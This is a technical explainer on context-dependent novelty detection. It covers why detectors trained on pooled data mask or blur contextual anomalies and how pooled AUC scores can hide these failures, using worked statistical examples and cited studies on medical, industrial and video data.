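# Context-dependent novelty detection: when what counts as normal depends on the patient, place or time

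## What does it mean for an input to be normal in one setting and novel in another?

Novelty detection is the task of finding inputs that do not fit a collection of normal examples. Banks use it to look for stolen credit cards, network operators to look for intruders, and engineers to look for failing machines. These events are rare and hard to collect, so most detectors learn from normal data alone and flag whatever departs from it. Such inputs are also called anomalies or outliers, usually with the same meaning. In their survey *Anomaly Detection*, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) distinguish novel patterns from anomalies because a novel pattern, such as a new topic in a news group, is typically added to the normal model once detected, whereas an anomaly is not.

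Whether an input is normal often depends on its context, meaning the circumstances in which it occurs. A heart rate of 150 beats per minute is ordinary for someone running uphill but alarming for the same person asleep in a chair. The context here is the person's activity. In other cases it is the patient, the machine, the camera scene or the season.

### Score, threshold and false alarms

Suppose a wrist monitor has recorded one person's heart rate during quiet rest, and the readings average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. A simple detector stores those two numbers and gives each new reading x a novelty score, |x − 70| / 10, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. A higher score means the reading is less like the normal data. A reading of 82 scores 1.2, and a reading of 150 scores 8.

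The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold. If normal readings follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2 flags about 5% of them. At one reading a minute, this false-alarm rate produces some 65 false alarms a day. A threshold of 3 reduces this to about four, but the detector then misses a real problem that scores only 2.5. The right threshold also depends on how much data the detector checks. *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011), a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, uses the standard approximation that the largest of n bell-curve scores is about √(2 ln n). That is roughly 3 for a hundred readings and a little over 5 for a million, so an extreme value should be less surprising in a larger dataset.

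Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If the person goes for a run with the resting detector still on, every reading near 150 scores about 8 and the alarm sounds throughout. A detector trained on running data, with an average of 150 and a standard deviation of 12, would score the same readings near 0. But it would give a resting pulse of 70 a score of almost 7, so each detector's scores are misleading in the other's context.

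### Contextual and behavioural attributes

Chandola and colleagues divide the attributes of a data point into contextual attributes, which define the setting, and behavioural attributes, whose values can be normal or abnormal within that setting. In a data set of world rainfall, longitude and latitude are contextual and the amount of rain is behavioural. In a temperature record, the date is contextual, and 35°F may be normal in winter and an anomaly in summer. In their shopping example, a person usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week, so spending $1,000 in a week in July is a contextual anomaly.

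Before any modelling starts, someone has to decide which variables are context and which are checked for anomalies, and that choice depends on what the alarm is for. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (Bindini, Perini and colleagues, 2025) uses the diameter of the aorta, the body's main artery, as its running example. The normal diameter depends on age, sex, height and weight. A cardiologist wants an alarm when the artery is too wide for the patient, but not just because the patient is short or overweight. Height and weight are therefore context variables here, although a different clinic might well check weight itself for anomalies.

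An input has behavioural attributes x and contextual attributes c. The distribution p(x|c) describes which values of x normally occur in context c. A contextual anomaly is an input with a low p(x|c) in its own context, although the same x would be normal in another. The distribution p(x) combines all contexts, so it can be high for a value of x that almost never occurs in the input's own context.

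It may seem enough to add the context as one more column and run an ordinary detector on everything. That detector estimates the joint distribution p(x, c), which is a third quantity. Since p(x, c) = p(x|c) · p(c), taking logarithms gives

−log p(x, c) = −log p(x|c) − log p(c).

The first term on the right measures how odd the value is for its context. The second measures how rare the context is, and a detector for contextual anomalies should leave it out. Bindini and colleagues show the effect of the second term on heights of girls that they simulated from the World Health Organization's growth curves, with far more young girls than older ones in the training data. An isolation forest, a standard algorithm that scores points by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest, missed girls who were too tall or too short for their age. It also flagged girls whose height was normal for their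 age, only because the data had few girls that age.

Conditioning on c works poorly when the context has hardly any past cases. Valko calls such points isolated, because with nothing comparable on record, nobody can say whether the value is unusual. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, build this limit into their definition: an input is contextually novel only if the input and the context are each already familiar and their combination is very unlikely, like a deer in a crowded city street. A tiger is absolutely novel in any context to a system that has never encountered one. Similarly, a pulse of 400 would be a cause for alarm, or a sign of a broken sensor, both at rest and on a run.

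There are three basic ways to build a detector when the data come from several contexts. A pooled detector learns from the normal data of all contexts and does not receive the context as an input. A per-context detector learns from the normal data of only one context, such as a single patient in seizure detection. A conditional detector learns from all contexts but also receives the context c as an input, so it estimates p(x|c) directly.

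### Where the idea comes from

Medicine had the idea decades before machine learning did. Paediatricians judge a child's height against a chart for the child's age and sex, and laboratories report blood values against a reference interval, the range that holds for comparable healthy people. Bindini and colleagues trace the statistical work on such charts and intervals back to 1972, and observe that it and the newer machine-learning literature do not draw on each other. The classic recipe fits a regression f that predicts the measurement from the context, and then computes

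z = (x − f(c)) / S,

where S is the typical size of the prediction error. A score above 2 is a common cut-off. This is the resting-pulse detector again, with an average that moves with the context. A single S for everyone causes trouble, however, because a cut-off of 2 is then too lax where healthy values cluster tightly and too strict where they scatter widely. Early authors split the data into groups to get round this, and in 1993 Douglas Altman proposed a second regression to predict the spread as well.

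In computer science the name dates from Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*. Their motive was practical: software that returns too many unremarkable points soon falls into disuse. The user first sorts the attributes into "environmental" ones, which nobody would regard as a sign of trouble in themselves, and "indicator" ones, which can be. The method then describes each set by a number of bell-shaped clusters, U₁, U₂, … for the environmental attributes and V₁, V₂, … for the indicators, and learns a table of probabilities P(Vⱼ|Uᵢ) that link them. To score a new point it works out which environmental clusters the point probably belongs to, looks up which indicator clusters usually go with those, and checks how likely the indicator values are:

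p(x|c) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ|c) Σⱼ P(Vⱼ|Uᵢ) p(x|Vⱼ).

Song and colleagues tested three ways of learning this model on more than 13 data sets. Bindini and colleagues object that the model can still overstate how odd a point is when its context is unusual. The joint distribution has the same problem.

In *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2007) called a doctor's decision A anomalous if p(A|C), its probability given the patient's condition C, fell below a threshold. They used the records of 2,287 people with pneumonia and looked at the decision to treat each patient in hospital or at home. Three physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and judged 23 decisions anomalous. A detector trained on all patients might flag routine care for a small group merely because the group is small. So for each case the researchers also tried learning from only the 40 most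 similar patients, giving more weight to attributes that help predict hospital admission.

Narrowing the comparison from all patients to 40 raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.80 with naive Bayes, a simple model that treats the symptoms as independent of one another once the decision is fixed. It made little difference with a richer model, a network that learned the dependencies among attributes from the data, which scored 0.81 with all patients and 0.80 with the 40. Hauskrecht and colleagues suggest that 40 cases are too few to fit the richer model well. At one setting, half of the alarms were correct and the detector caught 53% of the anomalous decisions. But the researchers had chosen 21 of the 100 test cases because a detector had already flagged them. After correcting for that, they expected about a third of the alarms to be correct and the detector to catch 30% of the anomalies.

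In later work by the group, Valko, Cooper and colleagues (2008) studied orders for a blood test that confirms a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, in *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems*. They created anomalies by reversing the recorded decision on whether to order the test. Their detector was correct in 15.6% of its alarms, compared with 7.2% for a rule-based detector like the hospital's, but the rule-based detector found more of the true cases (136 compared with 84). In *Conditional outlier detection for clinical alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010), the system raised 222 alerts from the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients, and 15 critical-care specialists assessed a subset of them. The specialists found alerts useful more often when the decision was more unusual. A journal article, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring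 and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues), followed in 2012. These papers date from 2007 to 2012 but were posted to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so their posting dates make them look new.

The 2009 survey by Chandola and colleagues established the vocabulary. It distinguishes contextual anomalies from point anomalies, which stand out from the data as a whole, and from collective anomalies, which are runs of values that are unusual together although each value is ordinary, such as a heart trace that stays at a normal low value for too long. It limits contextual methods to applications where contextual anomalies are meaningful and the contextual attributes are available.

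From 2019 on, researchers also built conditional models from deep neural networks. Some used variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. Such networks can handle images and sound, which a regression on a single measurement cannot.

### Kinds of context

In the growth chart, the context is two recorded facts, age and sex. Context is often harder to obtain. The position paper *Out of Context* (Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues, 2026) sorts contexts by how a detector can get access to them. Environmental context consists of external conditions that are either recorded or computable by a fixed rule from what is recorded. Latent context consists of unobserved factors that still shape the data. Modal context comes from an additional signal. For example, a wrist accelerometer provides little information about the heart, but it shows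 whether the wearer is running.

One example is a camera image of a person in a museum gallery. The time of day is environmental context, and so is whether the museum is open, which follows from the time and the museum's policy. The person's identity is modal context, which the system has to infer from the image and may get wrong. Whether the person has permission to be there is latent context. It doesn't appear in any signal, so the system must infer it from the person's identity, whether the museum is open, and the museum's policy. At night, a staff member on patrol is normal, but a stranger in the same spot is an anomaly. During opening hours, a visitor kneeling on the floor is normal, but a staff member doing so is suspicious.

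The boundaries are not sharp. Identity counts as modal in this example even though it comes from the same picture as the behaviour being judged, not from a second sensor. Older terms add to the confusion, since Song and colleagues use "environmental attributes" for all contextual attributes, including some that Wilkinghoff and colleagues would put in other categories. A builder needs to know whether c can be looked up or has to be guessed, because a wrong guess makes the detector compare x with the wrong standard.

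### Neighbouring problems

Contextual anomalies are easy to confuse with distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, or between the data of two contexts. Much of machine learning treats such a difference as a nuisance and tries to make models insensitive to it. That is sensible when a new wrist sensor reads heart rate three beats per minute too high, but harmful when the difference is between rest and exercise, because, as Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue, an insensitive detector has lost the information that separates a changed context from a real abnormality. A shift is a nuisance if the same true value of x should be judged the same way before and after it.

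Concept drift means that the standard of normality itself changes over time. Chandola and colleagues list it among the basic difficulties of the field, since normal behaviour "keeps evolving" and today's version may not represent the future. A cold day in January and a warm one in July are not drift, because the January standard returns the next year. If someone takes up running and their resting pulse settles at 55, that is drift, because their normal pulse has changed while the context, rest, has not. One test for drift is whether the same x in the same c would have received a different verdict a year ago. The distinction blurs if the date counts as part of the context, and Wilkinghoff and colleagues do treat slowly changing conditions as contexts that evolve.

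In open-set recognition, a classifier has to sort inputs into known classes and also notice inputs that belong to none of them. Wilkinghoff and colleagues regard this as a special case of contextual detection in which the class label plays the part of the context c. But the usual scoring rule accepts an input that fits any known class well, because it defines novelty, as Liu and colleagues do, as the smallest novelty score over all the known classes. A pulse of 150 fits the class "exercise" and would pass, even if the person is asleep. Contextual detection should flag that pulse because it is abnormal for someone sleeping, however well it fits exercise.

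## Why does a single detector trained on pooled data fail?

The most that a pooled detector can learn is the pooled distribution

p(x) = Σ p(c) p(x|c),

where the sum runs over all contexts and p(c) is the share of the training data that comes from context c. Spotting a contextual anomaly takes the individual terms p(x|c), and the sum mixes them together. This causes three problems. In masking, a novelty in one context resembles another context's normal data. In blurring, a simple model fills the gap between two contexts and accepts values that are normal in neither. And a single threshold can be far too high for one context and too low for another.

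A fix for one of these problems may not help with the other two, so the simple examples below treat each one separately. They use one measurement x and two contexts, A and B, with equal amounts of data. N(μ, σ²) stands for a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the square of the standard deviation.

### Masking

Suppose x follows N(0, 1) in context A and N(6, 1) in context B, and the training data contain equal amounts from each. In A, 6 is six standard deviations from the mean, and the density there is about 66 million times lower than at 0. In the pooled data, the density is about 0.2 at both points, and nearly all of the density at 6 comes from B. A detector that uses −log p(x) as its novelty score therefore gives 6 and 0 the same score, and hardly any input scores lower. Similarly, a detector misses a pulse of 150 in a sleeping person if its training data include pulses recorded during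 runs.

The problem also affects images. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle, which is normal on a highway and novel on a pedestrian walkway, while the reverse holds for a pedestrian. A single model trained on both scenes may learn to accept vehicles and pedestrians in both.

It may seem that a better model or more data would help. A short proof shows that neither can. Let s(x) be any novelty score that depends on x alone, and let X be a random normal input from A and Y a random normal input from B. Take the worst case, in which A's novelties look exactly like B's normal data and B's novelties look exactly like A's. In calculating the AUC, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, count a tie between a novelty and a normal input as half. This gives

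AUC in A = Pr(s(Y) > s(X)) + ½ Pr(s(Y) = s(X)),

AUC in B = Pr(s(X) > s(Y)) + ½ Pr(s(X) = s(Y)).

For any pair, either Y scores higher, X scores higher, or they tie. These three probabilities add up to 1, so the two AUCs also add up to 1 and average 0.5, which is chance. The proof holds for any model and any amount of data. It also covers more than two contexts, as long as each context's novelties come equally often from the normal data of each of the others, because the two AUCs for each pair of contexts then add up to 1.

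A pooled detector can still do well in one context, but only by doing badly in the other. If 90% of the training data come from context A and 10% from context B, even the exact pooled density gives B's values higher novelty scores because they are rarer. The AUC is about 0.98 in A and 0.02 in B. A conditional detector that scores x by its distance from the mean of its own context has an AUC above 0.9999 in both.

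In practice, only some novelties look like another context's normal data. If a share q of the novelties in each context do, the average AUC is at most 1 − q/2, even if the detector perfectly separates the rest from normal data. With q = 0.3, the limit is 0.85.

The best possible ranking for one context is the worst possible for the other. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, recall a classic result that the likelihood ratio, the density of the novelties divided by the density of the normal data, gives the highest possible AUC. For A this ratio is p(x|B)/p(x|A), and for B it is the reciprocal, which reverses the ranking.

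Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no score beats chance against every kind of novelty, even if the designer knows the exact distribution of the normal data. Every detector relies on an assumption about where novelties will appear, usually that they lie away from the training data. Pooling breaks that assumption because values near 6, which are far outside A's training data, fall in the middle of the pooled data.

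Fang and colleagues prove that if normal and novel inputs may overlap, no method that learns from normal data alone is guaranteed to approach the best achievable AUC for every kind of novelty as its data grow. Without overlap, a guarantee is possible, but only under further conditions, for example that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the method can represent a perfect scoring function.

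### Blurring

Now suppose the detector fits a single bell curve to the same pool, N(0, 1) and N(6, 1). The curve has mean 3 and variance 10, so its standard deviation is 3.16. A value of 3 is three standard deviations from the mean in both A and B, but it is the mean of the fitted curve, so it scores 0, the lowest possible score. The typical values 0 and 6 both score 0.95.

The variance comes from the law of total variance:

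Var(x) = E[Var(x|c)] + Var(E[x|c]).

The first term is the average variance within a context, which is 1 here. The second is the variance of the context means around the overall mean, which is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this law to argue for conditional detectors, since a detector that conditions on c only has to handle the variance within each context.

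The extra spread makes the detector less sensitive. With a threshold of 2, it raises an alarm only below −3.3 or above 9.3, so a high reading in A must be more than nine standard deviations above A's mean to trigger one. The false-alarm rate also falls from the intended 5% to about 0.05%, which someone who looks only at false alarms might mistake for an improvement.

The effect of pooling depends on the distance d between the two contexts' means. If the contexts are equally common and have the same variance σ², the pooled variance is σ² + d²/4. With σ = 1, pooling does little harm at d = 1, where the standard deviation rises only from 1 to 1.12, but at d = 6 the standard deviation more than triples.

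If the wrist monitor from the previous section records resting and running pulses equally often, the pooled readings have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of about 41. A pulse of 110 then scores 0, although it is four standard deviations above the resting average and more than three below the running average.

### Over-generalisation in neural networks

Neural networks can also fail to distinguish contexts. Many detectors are autoencoders or similar networks that learn to reconstruct normal inputs and use the reconstruction error as the novelty score. This assumes that the network will reconstruct novelties badly because it wasn't trained on them, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from all the normal data.

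A linear autoencoder can miss novelties even when trained on a single context, and pooling contexts makes this worse. Suppose that each input has two measurements, that context A's normal data are points (t, 0) on the horizontal axis, and that context B's are points (0, t) on the vertical axis. An autoencoder for A needs only one number, t, as its code. It reconstructs (5, 5) as (5, 0), an error of 5, so the novelty is detected. But it also reconstructs (1000, 0) perfectly, even if t never exceeded 10 in training. An autoencoder for both contexts needs two numbers as its code, so it can copy every point in the plane, and the error for (5, 5) falls to 0.

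*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls such copying the "identical shortcut". A network layer computes y = xw + b, where w is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Training pushes y towards x, and the easiest solution is for w to become the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and for b to become 0. The layer then copies normal and novel inputs alike. The more varied the normal data, the harder it is to learn their structure, and the easier the shortcut is by comparison.

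They tested this on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, some with defects. Their networks reconstructed features that a separate, fixed image network had extracted from the photographs. When one network trained on all 15 categories, the reconstruction error kept falling, but the AUC rose to a peak and then dropped sharply. A simple fully connected network had a lower error when trained on the pooled data than when trained on each category separately, but it detected defects much worse. With separate training, the AUC kept rising as the error fell.

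Stopping training at the peak is impractical because finding the peak requires examples of novelties, which a builder usually lacks. The training error doesn't help locate the peak because it continues to improve afterward.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* that the shortcut is a weakness of the model, not a result of pooling alone. In their experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, a plain autoencoder learned the shortcut even from a single cluster of normal points. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise added to its inputs, avoided the shortcut on one cluster. When trained on several clusters, however, it also learned to reconstruct the space between them, which is the same mistake as accepting the value 3 in the bell-curve example. Larger networks reduced this problem but drew ragged boundaries around the normal data.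 The evidence consists of plots of toy data, but it separates the model's weakness from the effect of pooling, and the two are hard to tell apart in photographs.

Restricting the network too much causes a different error, in which it rebuilds an input from one category with the appearance of another. Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) call this "mis-reconstruction" in *BoRAD*. In the linear example, an autoencoder with a one-number code cannot reproduce both axes, so it makes large errors on normal points. Their method applies the law of total variance to the network's internal representation. It reduces the spread within each cluster to make copying harder, and preserves the spread between clusters to keep the categories distinct.

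Zhang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection*, explain why a bigger network may bring no gain. Let Δ be the average error on novel inputs minus the average error on normal ones. If both sets of errors follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, then

AUC = Φ(Δ / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below z. With Δ = 2σ the AUC is 0.92. They found that a deeper decoder, the part of the network that does the reconstructing, reduced the errors on normal and novel images alike. If both averages fall by the same amount, Δ and the AUC stay where they were. If the error on novelties falls further, so that Δ shrinks to σ, the AUC drops to 0.76. The formula depends on σ staying fixed, which a change of network does not guarantee.

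Some kinds of model don't have this problem. *GT-PSSM* (2026) describes a probabilistic detector for recordings from many sensors. The detector's fit to the training data and its detection performance, measured every five rounds of training, improved together. One likely reason is that a probability distribution must add up to 1, so a model that gives more probability to novelties has less left for normal data. Reconstruction error has no such limit, so a network that copies every input has an error of 0 on normal data and novelties alike.

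### One threshold for every context

Contexts can also share a mean and differ only in spread. Suppose x follows N(0, 1) in context A and N(0, 16) in context B, so the standard deviations are 1 and 4. The between-context term in the law of total variance is then 0. The pooled density falls as x moves away from 0, so even a perfect pooled detector ranks inputs by their distance from 0, regardless of context.

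A false-alarm rate of 5% over the whole pool requires a threshold distance of about 6.6. Practically all the false alarms then come from B, where 10% of normal readings lie beyond the threshold. At one reading a minute, that is 144 false alarms for each full day spent in B. In A, the detector misses a reading of 5, which is five standard deviations from the mean. A deviation at least that large would occur by chance only about once in 1.7 million readings.

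In this example, values farther from 0 are more unusual within each context, so the score ranks them correctly. King and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each context, which fully solves the problem here, since thresholds of 1.96 in A and 7.84 in B give 5% false alarms in each. Separate thresholds would not help with masking, where the pooled detector gives the values 0 and 6 the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

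The problem also lowers the AUC when a test ranks the inputs from all contexts in one list. A reading of 5 in A outscores almost every normal reading from A, so the AUC within A is almost 1. But it outscores only 79% of the normal readings from B, which lowers the AUC over the mixed list to 0.89.

Guo and colleagues measured this loss for several image detectors, each trained on all the categories in a collection together. They averaged the AUCs of the individual categories and also calculated one AUC for all the images together. The second collection, VisA, has photographs of 12 kinds of product. UniAD is the detector that You and colleagues developed, and Dinomaly2-B is one version of the detector that Guo and colleagues propose.

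| Detector | MVTec-AD, by category | MVTec-AD, mixed | VisA, by category | VisA, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | 0.946 | 0.850 | 0.924 | 0.839 |
| UniAD | 0.965 | 0.911 | 0.888 | 0.890 |
| ReContrast | 0.983 | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.932 |
| ViTAD | 0.983 | 0.889 | 0.905 | 0.833 |
| Dinomaly2-B | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.978 |

On MVTec-AD the four older detectors lose between 0.05 and 0.10. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the scores of one category's normal images and those of another's defects, even though normal and defective images are well separated within each category. UniAD loses nothing on VisA, so the loss is not inevitable. The comparison is slightly uneven because the average counts every category equally, whereas the mixed list gives more weight to categories with more images. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution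 Alignment* (2024) also reports a noticeable drop from mixing, and notes that researchers had previously tested such detectors one category at a time.

### Overlapping and separable contexts

Pooling does no harm if x has the same distribution in every context. If the distributions differ, the harm depends mainly on whether points that are novel in one context resemble normal data from another, and on whether the context can be inferred from x.

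Suppose that c can always be determined from x, as when a photograph shows a bottle, cracked or not. Then only one term in the pooled sum is above zero, so p(x) = p(c) p(x|c). This equals the joint density p(x, c) from the previous section, so the pooled score again includes the extra term −log p(c). Masking disappears, but the extra term still matters when contexts differ in size. If one context supplies half of the training data and another 1%, the term is larger for the rare context by log 50, or about 3.9. With bell curves of equal spread, an average input from the rare context scores as high as an input 2.8 standard deviations from the mean in the common one. Setting a separate threshold for each context corrects for this.

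Normal inputs may reveal their context even when novel ones do not. If normal inputs follow N(0, 1) in context A and N(6, 1) in context B, a rule that assigns values below 3 to A and the rest to B is right for 99.9% of them. But a novel value of 6 in A is completely masked, because it looks exactly like a normal input from B and the rule assigns it to B. The contexts are separable only if the fault leaves intact the features of x that identify the context. This is true of a cracked bottle, which still looks like a bottle, but not of a dangerous pulse in a sleeping person, which contains no sign of sleep.

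Many cases lie between these two. Zhang, Feng and Yang mention circuit boards that look similar but have different layouts. An empty spot could be correct on one board and a missing component on another, and the detector can tell which only if the rest of the image identifies the board. When products are clearly different, the image identifies the product, which may be why pooled detectors can do well on such collections. Masking is rare there, and the main difficulties are over-generalisation and the shared threshold.

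### Would a more flexible density model be enough?

A modern network that learned p(x) accurately would fix blurring, but not masking or the problem of the shared threshold. The true pooled density at 3 is 45 times lower than at 0 or 6, so a model that represents both peaks will give the value 3 a high novelty score. Masking would remain because the exact pooled density has a peak at 6, and the threshold problem would remain because the threshold of 6.6 came from the exact pooled distribution. Wilkinghoff and colleagues also argue that a more expressive model estimates the pooled density better, but that this density does not measure how unusual an input is in its own context.

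Flexible models also make mistakes of their own. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath discuss networks trained to estimate the density of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. These networks give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on, so they do worse than chance at telling the two apart. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors, which can persist even in models that generate good images. They reason that the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs should give house numbers a density of zero.

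Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, attribute the problem to density itself, because its value depends on how the data are recorded. If z = f(x) is another way of recording x, then p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|. For example, let z be the share of the pooled data that lies below x. No information is lost, since x can be recovered from z, but z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. The values 0, 3 and 6 now get the same score, and the gap between the contexts disappears.

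The two explanations rest on different assumptions. If novelties fall only where normal data never occur, their true density is zero however one records the data, and an exact model would catch them all. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is above zero everywhere. In either case, an exact density would not fix a pooled detector, because masked novelties lie within the range of the pooled normal data. The problem Le Lan and Dinh describe also affects the conditional density p(x|c), so a conditional detector still needs a sensible choice of measurements.

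Having p(x|A) and p(x|B) separately is still not enough if nobody records the context of each new input. Keeping the lower of the two novelty scores, the usual rule in open-set recognition, would let a 6 in A pass because it fits B. Keeping the higher score would flag every normal input, since even a normal 0 in A is six standard deviations from the mean of B. Wilkinghoff and colleagues conclude that a detector has to infer which context applies.

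The pooled data cannot show what the contexts are, either, because many different splits produce the same p(x). The pool with equal peaks at 0 and 6 could come from one context around 0 and another around 6, as assumed so far. But 90% of A's normal values might lie around 0 and 10% around 6, with the proportions reversed in B, or both contexts might have half their values around each peak. The density of the value 6 in A is about 0.000000006 in the first case, 0.04 in the second and 0.2 in the third, so the same reading is an emergency, uncommon or typical, although the pooled distribution is identical. More pooled data would therefore not identify the right split, and the two peaks a model finds may not correspond to the contexts that matter. Choosing between the splits requires a record of c for at least some inputs, another signal that depends on c, or an assumption about how the contexts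 differ.

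## How can test scores hide the failure?

A high AUC doesn't rule out these failures, and a detector that works well in every context can still have a mediocre AUC. The AUC depends on which pairs of inputs it compares, which data go into the test, and where the test's novelties come from.

### Two AUCs from the same scores

The pooled AUC is calculated by ranking the inputs from all contexts in one list, like the mixed columns in the previous section's table. The per-context AUC compares only inputs from the same context.

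Suppose that in context A normal inputs score 1 and novel inputs score 2, while in context B normal inputs score 3 and novel inputs score 4, with equal numbers of all four kinds. The AUC within each context is 1. When the contexts are pooled, the AUC falls to 0.75, because novel inputs from A score lower than normal inputs from B, and those pairs make up a quarter of all comparisons between a novel and a normal input.

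The pooled AUC can also be high when a detector cannot detect novelty within either context. Suppose a detector recognises only the context, so every input from A scores 0 and every input from B scores 1. The contexts are equally large, but 10% of A's inputs are novel and 90% of B's are. Within each context all scores tie, so the AUC is 0.5. But a random novel input comes from B with probability 0.9, and a random normal input comes from A with probability 0.9. The novel input therefore scores higher in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

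Both results follow from a formula that *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in clinical machine learning, gives for two groups of patients:

pooled AUC = Σₐ Σᵦ P(a | novel) · P(b | normal) · AUCₐᵦ.

Here AUCₐᵦ is the probability that a random novel input from context a scores higher than a random normal input from context b. P(a | novel) is the share of novel inputs that come from a, and P(b | normal) is the share of normal inputs that come from b. When a and b are the same context, AUCₐᵦ is the per-context AUC. The weights depend only on the test set, so adding novel inputs from context B can change the pooled AUC even if the detector stays the same.

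Kallus and Zhou introduced the comparisons between groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) to check risk scores for bias. They found disparities in scores for reoffending, income and cardiac arrest that were not evident from performance within each group. In both examples above, novel inputs from B always score higher than normal inputs from A, but novel inputs from A never score higher than normal inputs from B. A gap like this means that one context's scores are higher overall than the other's.

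*When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), a study of models that judge whether people perform exercises correctly, concludes that neither an AUC computed over all contexts together nor one computed within each context is right for every use. Comparisons between patients matter if one nurse handles all patients' alarms in order of score, but only comparisons within each patient matter if each patient has their own threshold.

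The per-context AUC also leaves out some contexts, because it can be computed only where there are both novel and normal inputs. In the exercise study, only 51 of the 60 combinations of person and exercise had both correct and incorrect repetitions. A per-patient AUC for seizure detection leaves out any patient who never has a seizure, however many false alarms the detector gives them.

### How large the difference is in surveillance video

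In *Look Inside Each Video*, Song and Lee (2026) measured the difference for detectors that give each frame of a surveillance video a novelty score. Each video is a narrow context, covering one place and one stretch of time. Most of the detectors they tested learn from videos labelled only as containing an anomaly or not, so they see anomalies in training, unlike most novelty detectors.

Let w be the share of all pairs whose two frames come from the same video. The pooled AUC is then w times the AUC within videos plus (1 − w) times the AUC between videos. In the four collections studied, w was between 0.07% and 0.39%. Even if a detector's AUC within videos rose from 0.5 to 1, the pooled AUC would rise by less than 0.002.

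Song and Lee then trained classifiers that give a whole video a single score and repeat it for every frame. These classifiers can't locate an event within a video, so their AUC within videos is exactly 0.5. The best of them still had pooled AUCs between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the collection. On ShanghaiTech, a collection of campus surveillance videos, one reached a pooled AUC of 0.972, close to the 0.977 of CLIP-TSA, an established detector whose AUC within videos was 0.826. Song and Lee also compared 180 pairs of detector set-ups, and in 78 pairs the one with the higher pooled AUC had the lower AUC within videos. They didn't estimate the uncertainty of these differences, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

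How much the pooled AUC hides varies between detectors. Song and Lee replaced every frame's score with the average for its video, which removes all information about when something happens. In 120 runs of detectors trained on labelled videos, the pooled AUC kept a median of 98.8% of its margin above 0.5. Other kinds of detector gave mixed results. In the table, LAVAD and VADTree need no training on labelled videos, and TrajVAD-P and Jigsaw-VAD learn from normal video only.

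| Detector | Test collection | Pooled AUC | AUC within videos | Pooled AUC after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAD | XD-Violence | 0.854 | 0.648 | 0.853 |
| VADTree | UCF-Crime | 0.847 | 0.742 | 0.821 |
| TrajVAD-P | ShanghaiTech | 0.886 | 0.916 | 0.619 |
| Jigsaw-VAD | Avenue | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.653 |

The composition of the test set explains part of the contrast. A detector that gives each video a single score can reach a pooled AUC of at most 0.98 on the ShanghaiTech test set used for detectors trained on labelled videos, but only 0.76 on the one used for detectors trained on normal video. Detectors gain less from recognising the video when novelties are spread more evenly over the videos.

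The pooled AUC can also be too imprecise to distinguish between detectors. In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) resampled the 290 test videos in UCF-Crime 1,000 times and compared detectors on each sample. Among six detectors built on the same image features, differences in pooled AUC were reliable for none of the 15 pairs, while differences in AUC within videos were reliable for five.

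Abdulaziz and Bondarev also looked at normal footage alone. All the detectors tended to score videos differently depending on resolution or colour encoding, although neither indicates an anomaly. The researchers warn that a detector could therefore keep raising false alarms on some cameras without the pooled AUC revealing it. In their data, though, this bias affected normal and anomalous frames alike and mostly cancelled out in the pooled AUC.

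### False alarms at a shared threshold

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling every score. The AUC within each context stays the same even if each context has its own transformation. For example, adding 100 to every score from context B leaves the AUC within B unchanged, but if the threshold was set for context A, every normal input from B now triggers an alarm.

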